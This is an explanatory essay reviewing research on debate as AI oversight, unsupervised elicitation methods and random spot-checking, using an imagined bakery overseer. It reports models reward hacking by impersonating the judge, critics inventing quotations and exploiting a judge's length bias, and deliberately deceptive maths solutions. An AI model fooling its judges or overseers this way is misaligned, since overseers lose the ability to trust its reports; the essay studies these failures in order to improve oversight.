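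## How well do judges do when they cannot see the evidence?

In experiments with human and language-model judges, how often a debate led to the right verdict depended a good deal on what the judge could check.

### Quotations from a hidden story

Many early experiments used a reading test. Two debaters who had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read it chose between them. Julian Michael describes this work in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. In 2023 he and his colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters and found that human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues got the same result in 2024 with language models as the debaters. They also found that as the debaters became better at winning, the judge became better at finding the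 right answer.

Khan's study found the opposite trend for consultancy, but Michael points out that its AI judge believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. For *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a judge whose confidence was more realistic, and found that better debaters still led to more accurate verdicts.

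These judges had an outside check. The debaters could choose which sentences of the story to quote, but the experimenters guaranteed that the quotations were genuine. These are the best-known results in favour of debate, but they don't measure how well a judge would do with coherence alone.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared the hidden-story test with problems in mathematics, programming and logic that the judge could read in full. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those problems, and debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage in the reading tests also shrank when the judge could see the story, which suggests that debate had helped partly by giving the judge evidence.

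### Checking an answer in full view

In that paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debates, a critic then said whether it agreed and why, while the consultancies had no critic. In both formats, the judge saw the problem and the answer and had to say whether the answer was right.

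The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed the correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater; judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
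|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B; Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6; Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B; GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B; Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but was still significant. In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, so a judge can use a good objection without being able to solve the problem.

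In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and having a critic made the judge check less. GPT-OSS-20B tended to summarise the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to separate these two causes from each other or from general ability. Still, the result suggests that adding a critic to make a judge more careful can have the opposite effect.

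Later speeches had almost no effect on the verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the debate's effect came from the critic's first objection, which typically pointed to an input on which the program failed or an example that the proposed rule didn't fit. The judge could then check the objection against the problem in front of it, as the overseer checked the sixth line of the ledger.

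### Training a model to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge's verdict was its reward. In the debates, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was higher when the judge approved less of the solution. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

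In the baseline, the rewards kept rising while the solutions got worse. The model learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its solutions, and did so in about 90 per cent of them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solutions didn't decline in the same way. Peak accuracy with a critic was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent in the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded directly for correct answers.

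This is good evidence for debate, but the result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge by default. They prevented this by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

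Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them, even though it had the solution in front of it. Letting the first player reply repaired much of the damage. In the reading tests, a genuine quotation was valuable because someone had already verified it, but here the judge could check quotations itself and mostly didn't.

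Another test suggests that telling the truth may not be the easiest way to persuade a judge. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, using the correct answers to determine which verdict was right. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones in a separate test.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that needs less compute. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many answers to each question and favoured the ones that a weaker judge liked best. On programming questions, this raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed the problem, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no measurable further gain, which fits the finding that a single critique provides nearly all the benefit. However, the experiment had only 28 questions,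 and Kenton and colleagues got no benefit from critics that didn't learn alongside the solver. A fixed critic may be enough until the solver learns to get around it.

### Judges with only what they already know

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues gave judges much less to check. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known facts from science and technology, such as 1970s American policy on supersonic aircraft. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges weren't experts, and the researchers chose them so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The judges answered before and after the debate.

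Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who questioned a single consultant. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but that group started well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. More than half of the gain could therefore have come from people abandoning a false belief without finding the true one. With roughly a hundred judges in the group, 57.6 per cent isn't clearly better than guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

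The models had much less room to improve, because they already knew most of the answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could have been chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent. The researchers also instructed some judges to hold the false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was then right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4 to 20 per cent. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to change the judge's mind. That is plausible, but these models had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give it up for good reasons, so some may have been following the first instruction.

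Groups of models did no better overall. In panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer 26 per cent of the time and a wrong one 18 per cent. In panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models judged 89.61 per cent of answers correctly, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge. Debating one another made the judges less accurate.

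People who don't know the answer may also trust the machine. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people working alone and the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People did best when they asked it nothing. Many had probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. That strategy raises the score without anyone catching a mistake, and an overseer who knows nothing about rye sales could use it only by approving the report.

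In a new test, Recchia and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 alone answered 75 per cent of hard questions correctly, while people who could talk to it got 69 per cent right. People who also read a short argument for each answer got 73 per cent. In their main experiment, 106 people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

### Detective stories without the story

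Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came closer to testing a text-only overseer. Their 369 participants each read a debate between language models about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told the debaters to use only facts from the story, but didn't show the story to the participants. Participants could not have known the answer beforehand unless they had already read the story.

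In most of the debates, one side used one of four styles meant to exploit a bias in the judge: using jargon, arguing at greater length, relying on fallacies or repeatedly returning to facts it had presented at the start. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The effect was statistically significant for the four styles together but not for any one of them. The researchers kept only debates in which the style had swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in an ordinary debate.

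A more basic problem is that the judges were right only about 51 per cent of the time, and they did no better in the debates without any manipulation. Even when they gave one of the top two confidence ratings, they were right less than half the time. In Carro's experiment, by contrast, people who were at least 75 per cent confident after a debate were right 74 per cent of the time.

The detective stories were a hard test because Liu and colleagues chose as the innocent suspect the person readers of the full story most often wrongly accused. Seeing the whole text might therefore not have helped much. In the debates without manipulation, judges were right 75 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the order of speaking, but there were only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate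 about a given story, so the difference might come partly from the stories themselves.

Persuasion experiments suggest why style can matter so much. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change strangers' minds about British policy. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Its typical message was 294 words long, while the debaters' was 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

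The AI normally made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and about 12 under the limit. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Listeners' sense that the other party had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. A long list of claims can make a case look well supported, whether or not the claims are true.

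Hackenburg and colleagues studied opinions, and nobody argued for the other side. An opponent in a debate could point out false claims, but couldn't answer 37 of them in 100 words, and in the detective debates the other side did get to reply. The effect on opinion also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but that is little help to an overseer who has to approve the accounts as soon as she has read them.

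### Contradictions, knowledge and evidence

Debate might help a judge by exposing contradictions, reminding her of things she already knows, or showing her evidence she can check. No experiment has measured all three at once, so nobody knows how much each contributes to the benefit, though some experiments isolate one of them fairly well.

Prior knowledge is the easiest to separate, because researchers can ask for the judge's answer before the debate. In Carro's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79 per cent after the debate but had done better before reading the arguments. Without that first answer, the 79 per cent would look like a success for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested the judge on its own, which serves the same purpose. The detective stories largely remove prior knowledge, so the score of 51 per cent on them is more informative than a higher score on general knowledge would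 be.

There is less evidence about contradictions. The researchers classified the explanations of 242 participants in the detective experiment, and only 9 gave a contradiction as their main reason. Another 56 relied on physical evidence described in the debate, and they were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest. But people don't always know why they reached a verdict, and the experiment used so few stories that the physical evidence may just have happened to point to the right person in some of them. The debaters were also told not to invent facts, so there may have been few contradictions to find.

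Contradictions mattered more in the programming problems and puzzles, but these were contradictions between an answer and a problem that the judge could read. A program can be internally consistent and still fail on a particular input. The critic's objection is useful because the judge can try the input, and in Elasky's experiment debate helped only the judges that kept checking. This suggests that checkable evidence accounts for the largest part of the benefit, although a comparison of five pairs of models can't establish that.

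A cleaner test would show two groups of judges the same debates about a hidden story, with the same quotations, but guarantee to only one group that the quotations were genuine. Judges would also answer before the debates, to measure what they already knew. Any difference between the groups would then come from the guarantee, because both would see equally coherent arguments. None of these 2026 experiments made that comparison. Comparing the detective stories with the earlier reading tests is a poor substitute, because the stories, debaters and judges all differed.

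## Can a model be trained towards truth by consistency alone?

Every form of debate needs a judge and something she can check, but some researchers have tried to do without either. A language model's answers don't always reflect the facts it learned in pretraining, perhaps because it also learned to imitate people's mistakes or because people rewarded it for answers that only looked right. If those facts fit together better than false claims do, developers could use consistency to find them without having any correct answers themselves. Researchers call this unsupervised elicitation. It comes close to an experimental test of coherentism, since the search seems to rely only on how well the model's own claims fit together.

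### A statement and its opposite

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed the first well-known method, contrast-consistent search. It ignores what the model writes and looks for the answer inside the network:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both through the model and record its activations, the numbers that its layers compute along the way.
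3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes", and do the same for "No", so that the two groups no longer differ just because of their last word.
4. Fit a probe, a simple formula that turns a statement's activations into a probability that it is true.

If the probe gives the "Yes" statement probability p⁺ and the "No" statement p⁻, its loss on that question is

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

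Fitting the probe means minimising the average loss. The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. Without the second part, a probe that always answered 0.5 would have zero loss. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, and the models' own answers 67.2 per cent. Probes fitted with correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put absurd answers before the questions, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's own accuracy then fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. So the activations still contained information about the correct answers that was missing from the model's own answers.

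The loss doesn't determine which answers are true. A probe that gave 0 to every truth and 1 to every falsehood would have the same perfect score as one that did the opposite. The bakery's owner had the same problem, because he could reverse every verdict about August and still satisfy the same number of constraints. Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading was more accurate, and they needed correct answers to know which one that was.

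They also suggested a way to tell, without them, which group of statements is true. If two statements have opposite values, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" produces a falsehood. The group that the joined statement falls into must therefore be the false one. This relies on knowing what "and" means. If we swap true and false throughout, "and" follows the rules for "or", and the reversed system is still consistent. An overseer who reads English can rule out the reversed system, but she is then using her knowledge of the language as well as the consistency of the answers.

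### Even-numbered invoices

Truth and its reverse are far from the only candidates. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any way of answering the questions can pass the test. Suppose that ten questions ask whether customers have paid invoices 1 to 10, and that a probe says yes to the even numbers and no to the odd ones. Let h be 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

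p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) = h − h = 0, and min(h, 1 − h) = 0.

The loss is zero, the lowest possible. The calculation doesn't depend on what h stands for, so every other list of yes and no answers has a probe with zero loss too. Only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists for ten invoices is right.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. If the loss treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, as a corrected version does, any probe can be changed to give any chosen list of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the list, replacing both of its probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with one minus their value flips the verdict.

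This is the alternative-systems objection in mathematical form, and it holds exactly. But as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the theorems show only that these probes exist. A real probe can use only what it can easily read from the activations, so it will tend to pick up whatever is most prominent there, which could be the truth.

In their experiments, probes trained for consistency often found something other than truth. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic test, the prompt included the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random. The probes' outputs then matched Alice's opinion. In a third test, the prompt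 described an Alice who disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Almost half of the probes matched Alice's wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

The Alice test reveals a more serious problem than the banana test, because a person's opinions can be as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore doubt that more consistency rules would help. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups or superstitious people believe, and those beliefs will pass most of the consistency tests that knowledge passes. Russell made the same point about novels. The experimental evidence is a little weaker than the argument, because the probe in the Alice test may only have detected whether the word "positive" appeared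 twice.

Consistency may not have contributed much even when the method worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that principal component analysis (PCA) gave largely the same answers as contrast-consistent search. PCA finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores consistency. So the method probably did well in 2022 because truth was the most prominent difference between the paired statements. If so, the probes' connection to the world came from pretraining rather than from the consistency objective.

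### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asks for much more than consistency. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model could guess each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions.

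The sum is the labels' mutual predictability, and α, usually 50, is its weight. Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse; and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Consistency requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four ways to label them. Two of these follow a single pattern, favouring honesty in both pairs or dishonesty in both. The honest pattern scores higher because the model already associates honesty with being harmless.

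For a realistic number of examples, nobody could try every set of labels, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and remove any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples with a logical connection to labelled ones get priority.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
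4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples involved and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by d, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.

The last step lets the search recover from early mistakes. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61 per cent chance of being kept at the start, but only about a 2 per cent chance after 1,000 steps. After the search, the researchers train the model on the resulting labels.

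| Task | Trained on ICM's labels | Trained on correct labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

Five people hired for the blog task were right only 60 per cent of the time. So a model trained without correct labels did about as well as one trained with them, and on this task it did far better than the people who might have supervised it. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as a chat assistant. Another Anthropic model, trained to score responses, rated it about as highly on average as a version trained with human labels. The ICM version did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

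Anyone who thinks coherence is useless has to explain these impressive results, and some of the follow-up tests suggest an explanation. Removing the rule against contradictions made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. But the rule was essential when models had to judge which of two responses was more helpful, because without it the search almost always ended with the same label on every example. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success. They also found that ICM's labels trained better models than equally accurate labels with randomly scattered mistakes. They suspect that ICM's labels are closer to how the model understands the task. The method seems to extract the model's existing judgments, which were usually right on these tasks.

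### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task they expected their method, ICM, to fail. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to label which of two poems this person would prefer, without telling it about the preference. ICM did no better than guessing.

This failure is unsurprising, since no person could have guessed the preference either. But it shows that the alternative-systems objection applies even to a method that otherwise does very well. The rule "poems about the sun are better" gives a perfectly consistent set of labels, in which anyone who has noticed the rule can predict each label from the others, but so do countless other rules. ICM chooses the rule that is most natural to the pretrained model, so more searching won't help if the overseer has a different rule in mind.

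The bakery would be even harder. The overseer can explain what she means by "paid", which the sun-lover didn't do, but the model can't learn from her explanation whether a customer has paid invoice 7. ICM can bring out what a model has already learned or could work out from the example it is given. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, common misconceptions appear in many texts alongside their corrections, and a blog post's style is visible on the page. But the bakery's bank balance wasn't in any model's training text, so a score of 77 per cent on maths problems gives no reason to expect ICM to do better than guessing about the invoices.

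### Coherence as a single probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. Suppose that a model answers a series of questions with a₁, a₂ and so on. They define the coherence of the answers as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

If the model obeys the laws of probability, this is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together, and the order doesn't matter. Real language models obey these laws only approximately.

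In one of their examples, people choose sauces for burgers and chips. Thirty per cent have mayonnaise with both, and the other 70 per cent never have it. Of that 70 per cent, half have mustard on their burgers and, independently, half have ketchup with their chips. If we pick the sauce for each food separately, mayonnaise comes last for both, at 30 per cent against 35 for mustard or ketchup. But mayonnaise with both has a probability of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for mustard and ketchup, so it is the most coherent pair. Its coherence is −1.74, so an efficient code could describe it in 1.74 bits on average, while mustard and ketchup would take 2.51. In general, the more coherent a set of answers is, the fewer bits are needed to describe it to someone who shares the model's expectations.

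The probability that all the statements are true was a poor measure of how well two witnesses agreed. If we define coherence as that probability, a more coherent set of answers is one to which the model assigned a higher probability before seeing any evidence. Coherence is then exactly as reliable a guide to truth as those prior probabilities.

To find coherent answers, Qiu and colleagues start with any set of answers, pick a question, and have the model answer it again in light of all its other answers. Repeating this many times tends to produce highly coherent sets. ICM scores coherence in a very similar way, except that it conditions each label on all the others and not just on the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues say that debate is an exact instance of their procedure, in which the two questions are why a claim is correct and why it is incorrect, and each side keeps rewriting its argument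 in reply to the other's. This describes the exchange fairly and shows that the two arguments will come to fit each other, but it leaves out the judge, who still has to decide which is right.

They also prove a guarantee about accuracy. Suppose that someone knows the correct answers to N questions, drawn at random from the full set, and picks the set of answers with the best combination of coherence and accuracy on those N. Let B be the number of bits it would take to describe all the correct answers to someone with the model's expectations. Then, except with probability δ,

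accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = 2B + log₂ e.

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 77 per cent if the truth takes 10 bits to describe and 36 per cent if it takes 100 bits. At 300 bits there is no guarantee. There is also no guarantee without any known answers (N = 0), which is the case people hope to use these methods for.

A further theorem shows that the best guarantee of this type comes from the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest available. They add that this is a worst-case guarantee and that they haven't compared their method with rival ones. In their view, training can succeed without labels because the supervision is already in the pretrained prior, the probabilities the model learned from text before it was given the task. They support this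 with a conjecture and an informal argument, but not a proof. The argument also assumes that what people write is a good guide to what is true, which is more plausible for some subjects, such as arithmetic, than for others, such as astrology.

### The prior as a witness

The pretrained prior does the work that C. I. Lewis assigned to initial credibility. Suppose that consistency has narrowed ten yes-no questions down to two possible lists, the correct answers and their exact reverse. Suppose also that the model, taking each question separately, gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6. Multiplying the probabilities makes the correct list more probable than its reverse by a factor of

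(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 57.7.

Ten of Lewis's independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, supplied the same factor. If the model gave each correct answer a probability of 0.5, the factor would be 1 and consistency would favor neither list, much as agreement among independent witnesses with no credibility proves nothing. At 0.4, the false list would be 57.7 times as probable as the true one, so consistency can amplify a slight bias toward error as much as a slight bias toward truth.

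Qiu and colleagues accept a condition of this kind. The model may be wrong about many individual questions, but the true answers, taken together, must be more probable under its prior than a typical set of answers drawn from that prior. Otherwise, they say, the search may settle on a coherent but false set of answers. Their claim that coherence optimization "amplifies this existing truthful tendency" and doesn't create it from scratch is almost a definition of weak foundationalism.

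A coherentist could object that the prior is just more of the model's beliefs. On this view, ICM involves nothing foundational, because it fits new labels into everything the model already believes, as an informed overseer does with a report. This describes the search correctly but doesn't explain why those beliefs are reliable. They came from text by people who had counted, measured and looked, much as Schlick said of the statements in science. A model pretrained on a library of consistent fairy tales could run the same search and would produce labels that fit the fairy tales, whether or not those labels were true of the world.

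Multiplying by the same factor ten times also assumes that the model's leanings on the ten questions are independent. A single misconception may make it lean the wrong way on all ten. The search would then make the misconception look better supported without any new evidence.

### How far to push it

In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, far too small to follow the mathematics, to judge GPT-5's solutions to hard maths problems. Some solutions were honest, but for others the researchers had told GPT-5 to be incorrect but convincing. When they scored each solution by how probable the judge found it on its own, the deceptive solutions scored higher. They then grouped about five solutions to related problems and measured how much more probable the judge found them together than separately. The honest solutions scored higher on this measure, which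 is the logarithm of the philosopher Shogenji's measure of coherence.

Qiu and colleagues plausibly suggest that a deceptive solution has to avoid truths that would expose it, which makes it fit less well with solutions to related problems. They also say that making answers plausible together across many contexts is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment doesn't support this, because GPT-5 was told to make its solutions convincing, not consistent with one another. A deceiver who knew about the test would work on making them consistent. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know whether the method would detect deception that arises naturally or from training against such a test.

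Their second experiment used coherence to improve a model's answers. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, answered 100 maths problems from GSM8K, then revised its answers in light of one another over 40 rounds. They ran this 100 times with different problems. In the best configuration, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. They also report a peak of 45.9 per cent, but this averages each run's best round, which can't be identified without the correct answers. An overseer who lacks those answers could expect something closer to 35.6 per cent. On a separate set of problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. The model's developer reports 44.4 per cent on the same benchmark when the model is prompted differently, so the gain probably came from abilities it already had.

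Pushing coherence too far made some runs collapse into a narrow range of poor answers. This happened when the model drew new answers only in light of its latest ones. Qiu and colleagues dealt with this by drawing about half of the new answers from the original model, the source of initial credibility, without the revised answers in view.

A test with Claude 3.5 Haiku shows what over-optimization can look like. The model answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as what to do after losing a job, and revised its answers over 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers stayed much the same, but the scientific ones drifted towards them in style. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model ended up writing of "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues say they chose a set-up that made the effect especially clear, and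 they measured style, not accuracy. Still, as the answers became more alike, the one about photosynthesis became less useful as an explanation.

They recommend stopping early, using fewer questions or accepting less coherence. But they assume that someone can choose the right amount by measuring accuracy or whatever else matters, and the coherence score cannot replace that outside check.

### A professor said so

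The tasks on which unsupervised elicitation seemed to work well had convenient features. Truth was usually the most prominent difference between the examples, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these features one at a time. They tested contrast-consistent search, PCA and several other methods on two Llama 3.1 models. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples based on the model's previous labels. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as ICM.

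Canavan and colleagues first gave models pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a sentence saying that a professor had reached the same answer as one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed dealing with prominent but irrelevant features by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the professor prompts and found no appreciable improvement.

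Believing a professor is usually sensible. Real-world text probably contains more right answers from professors than wrong ones, so the prior gives the professor's word some credibility. In this experiment the professor's word deserved no credibility, but the method can't detect that because it is never given a correct answer. Weak foundationalists usually discuss whether a source has enough initial credibility, whereas the problem here is that the model gives credibility to the wrong source. Making the labels fit together then tends to spread the mistake. An AI's report to the bakery's overseer could have a similar effect if it mentioned that an accountant had approved it.

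Canavan and colleagues then tested the methods on political statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. They still did when the prompt asked whether the statement was accurate, except for labels from ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions instead of relying on one. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better.

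The isolation objection needs some care here, because the labels did track a real feature of the statements, their political leaning. The methods detected this quite well, but they did not detect the fact the researchers had asked about. Someone who looked only at how well the labels fitted together could not have noticed that they tracked the wrong fact.

The second difficulty was imbalance, because an overseer who wants to detect fraud will usually have many honest examples and few or no dishonest ones. Canavan and colleagues had models distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and scored each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. That method ignored those examples and learned from correct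 labels on a much easier task, saying which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. On maths problems, imbalance mattered less than they expected. Contrast-consistent search and PCA did worse when trained only on correct solutions, but not when trained only on incorrect ones.

The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, such as that the law should recognise the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. Canavan and colleagues used a measure on which 50 per cent means the scores for the two kinds of claim look alike, and higher figures mean the method is more decisive about maths. Every method without correct labels on the task scored below 60 per cent, including some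 that were good at the maths. The alternative-systems objection applies here because liberals and conservatives can both give consistent answers, and no facts settle which answers are right. Yet the methods assigned truth scores to the political claims as confidently as they did to the maths. An overseer who saw only the scores would not know which ones concerned matters of fact.

Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and adding correct labels from an easy task to the consistency test. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. Their models were fairly small and had to answer without reasoning first, so a stronger model might do better. They also didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, as Wen and colleagues did. Mixing maths with politics is artificial, and some methods just learned to tell the two sets apart.

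They found these failures because they had correct labels to compare with. In a real case, someone would use unsupervised elicitation because no such labels existed, and the failure could go unnoticed until it caused serious harm. A model that had learned to call every tidy invoice "paid" would give consistent, confident labels for the bakery's whole year, and the bakery might not discover the errors until a cheque bounced.

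## How much outside checking does an overseer need?

The bakery's overseer can check some of the AI's claims against the bank's records or a customer's own books, without waiting for a cheque to bounce. Each outside check takes time, so she will want to know how few are enough.

### Sixty claims at random

Suppose that 5 per cent of the claims in a long report are false, and she checks 60 claims at random. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a true claim, so her chance of finding at least one error is

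1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks an overseer needs depends on how rare the false claims are, and hardly at all on the length of the report. Sixty checks work about as well on a million claims as on two thousand, which is encouraging for anyone supervising a system that writes faster than they can read.

| Share of claims that are false | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
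|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

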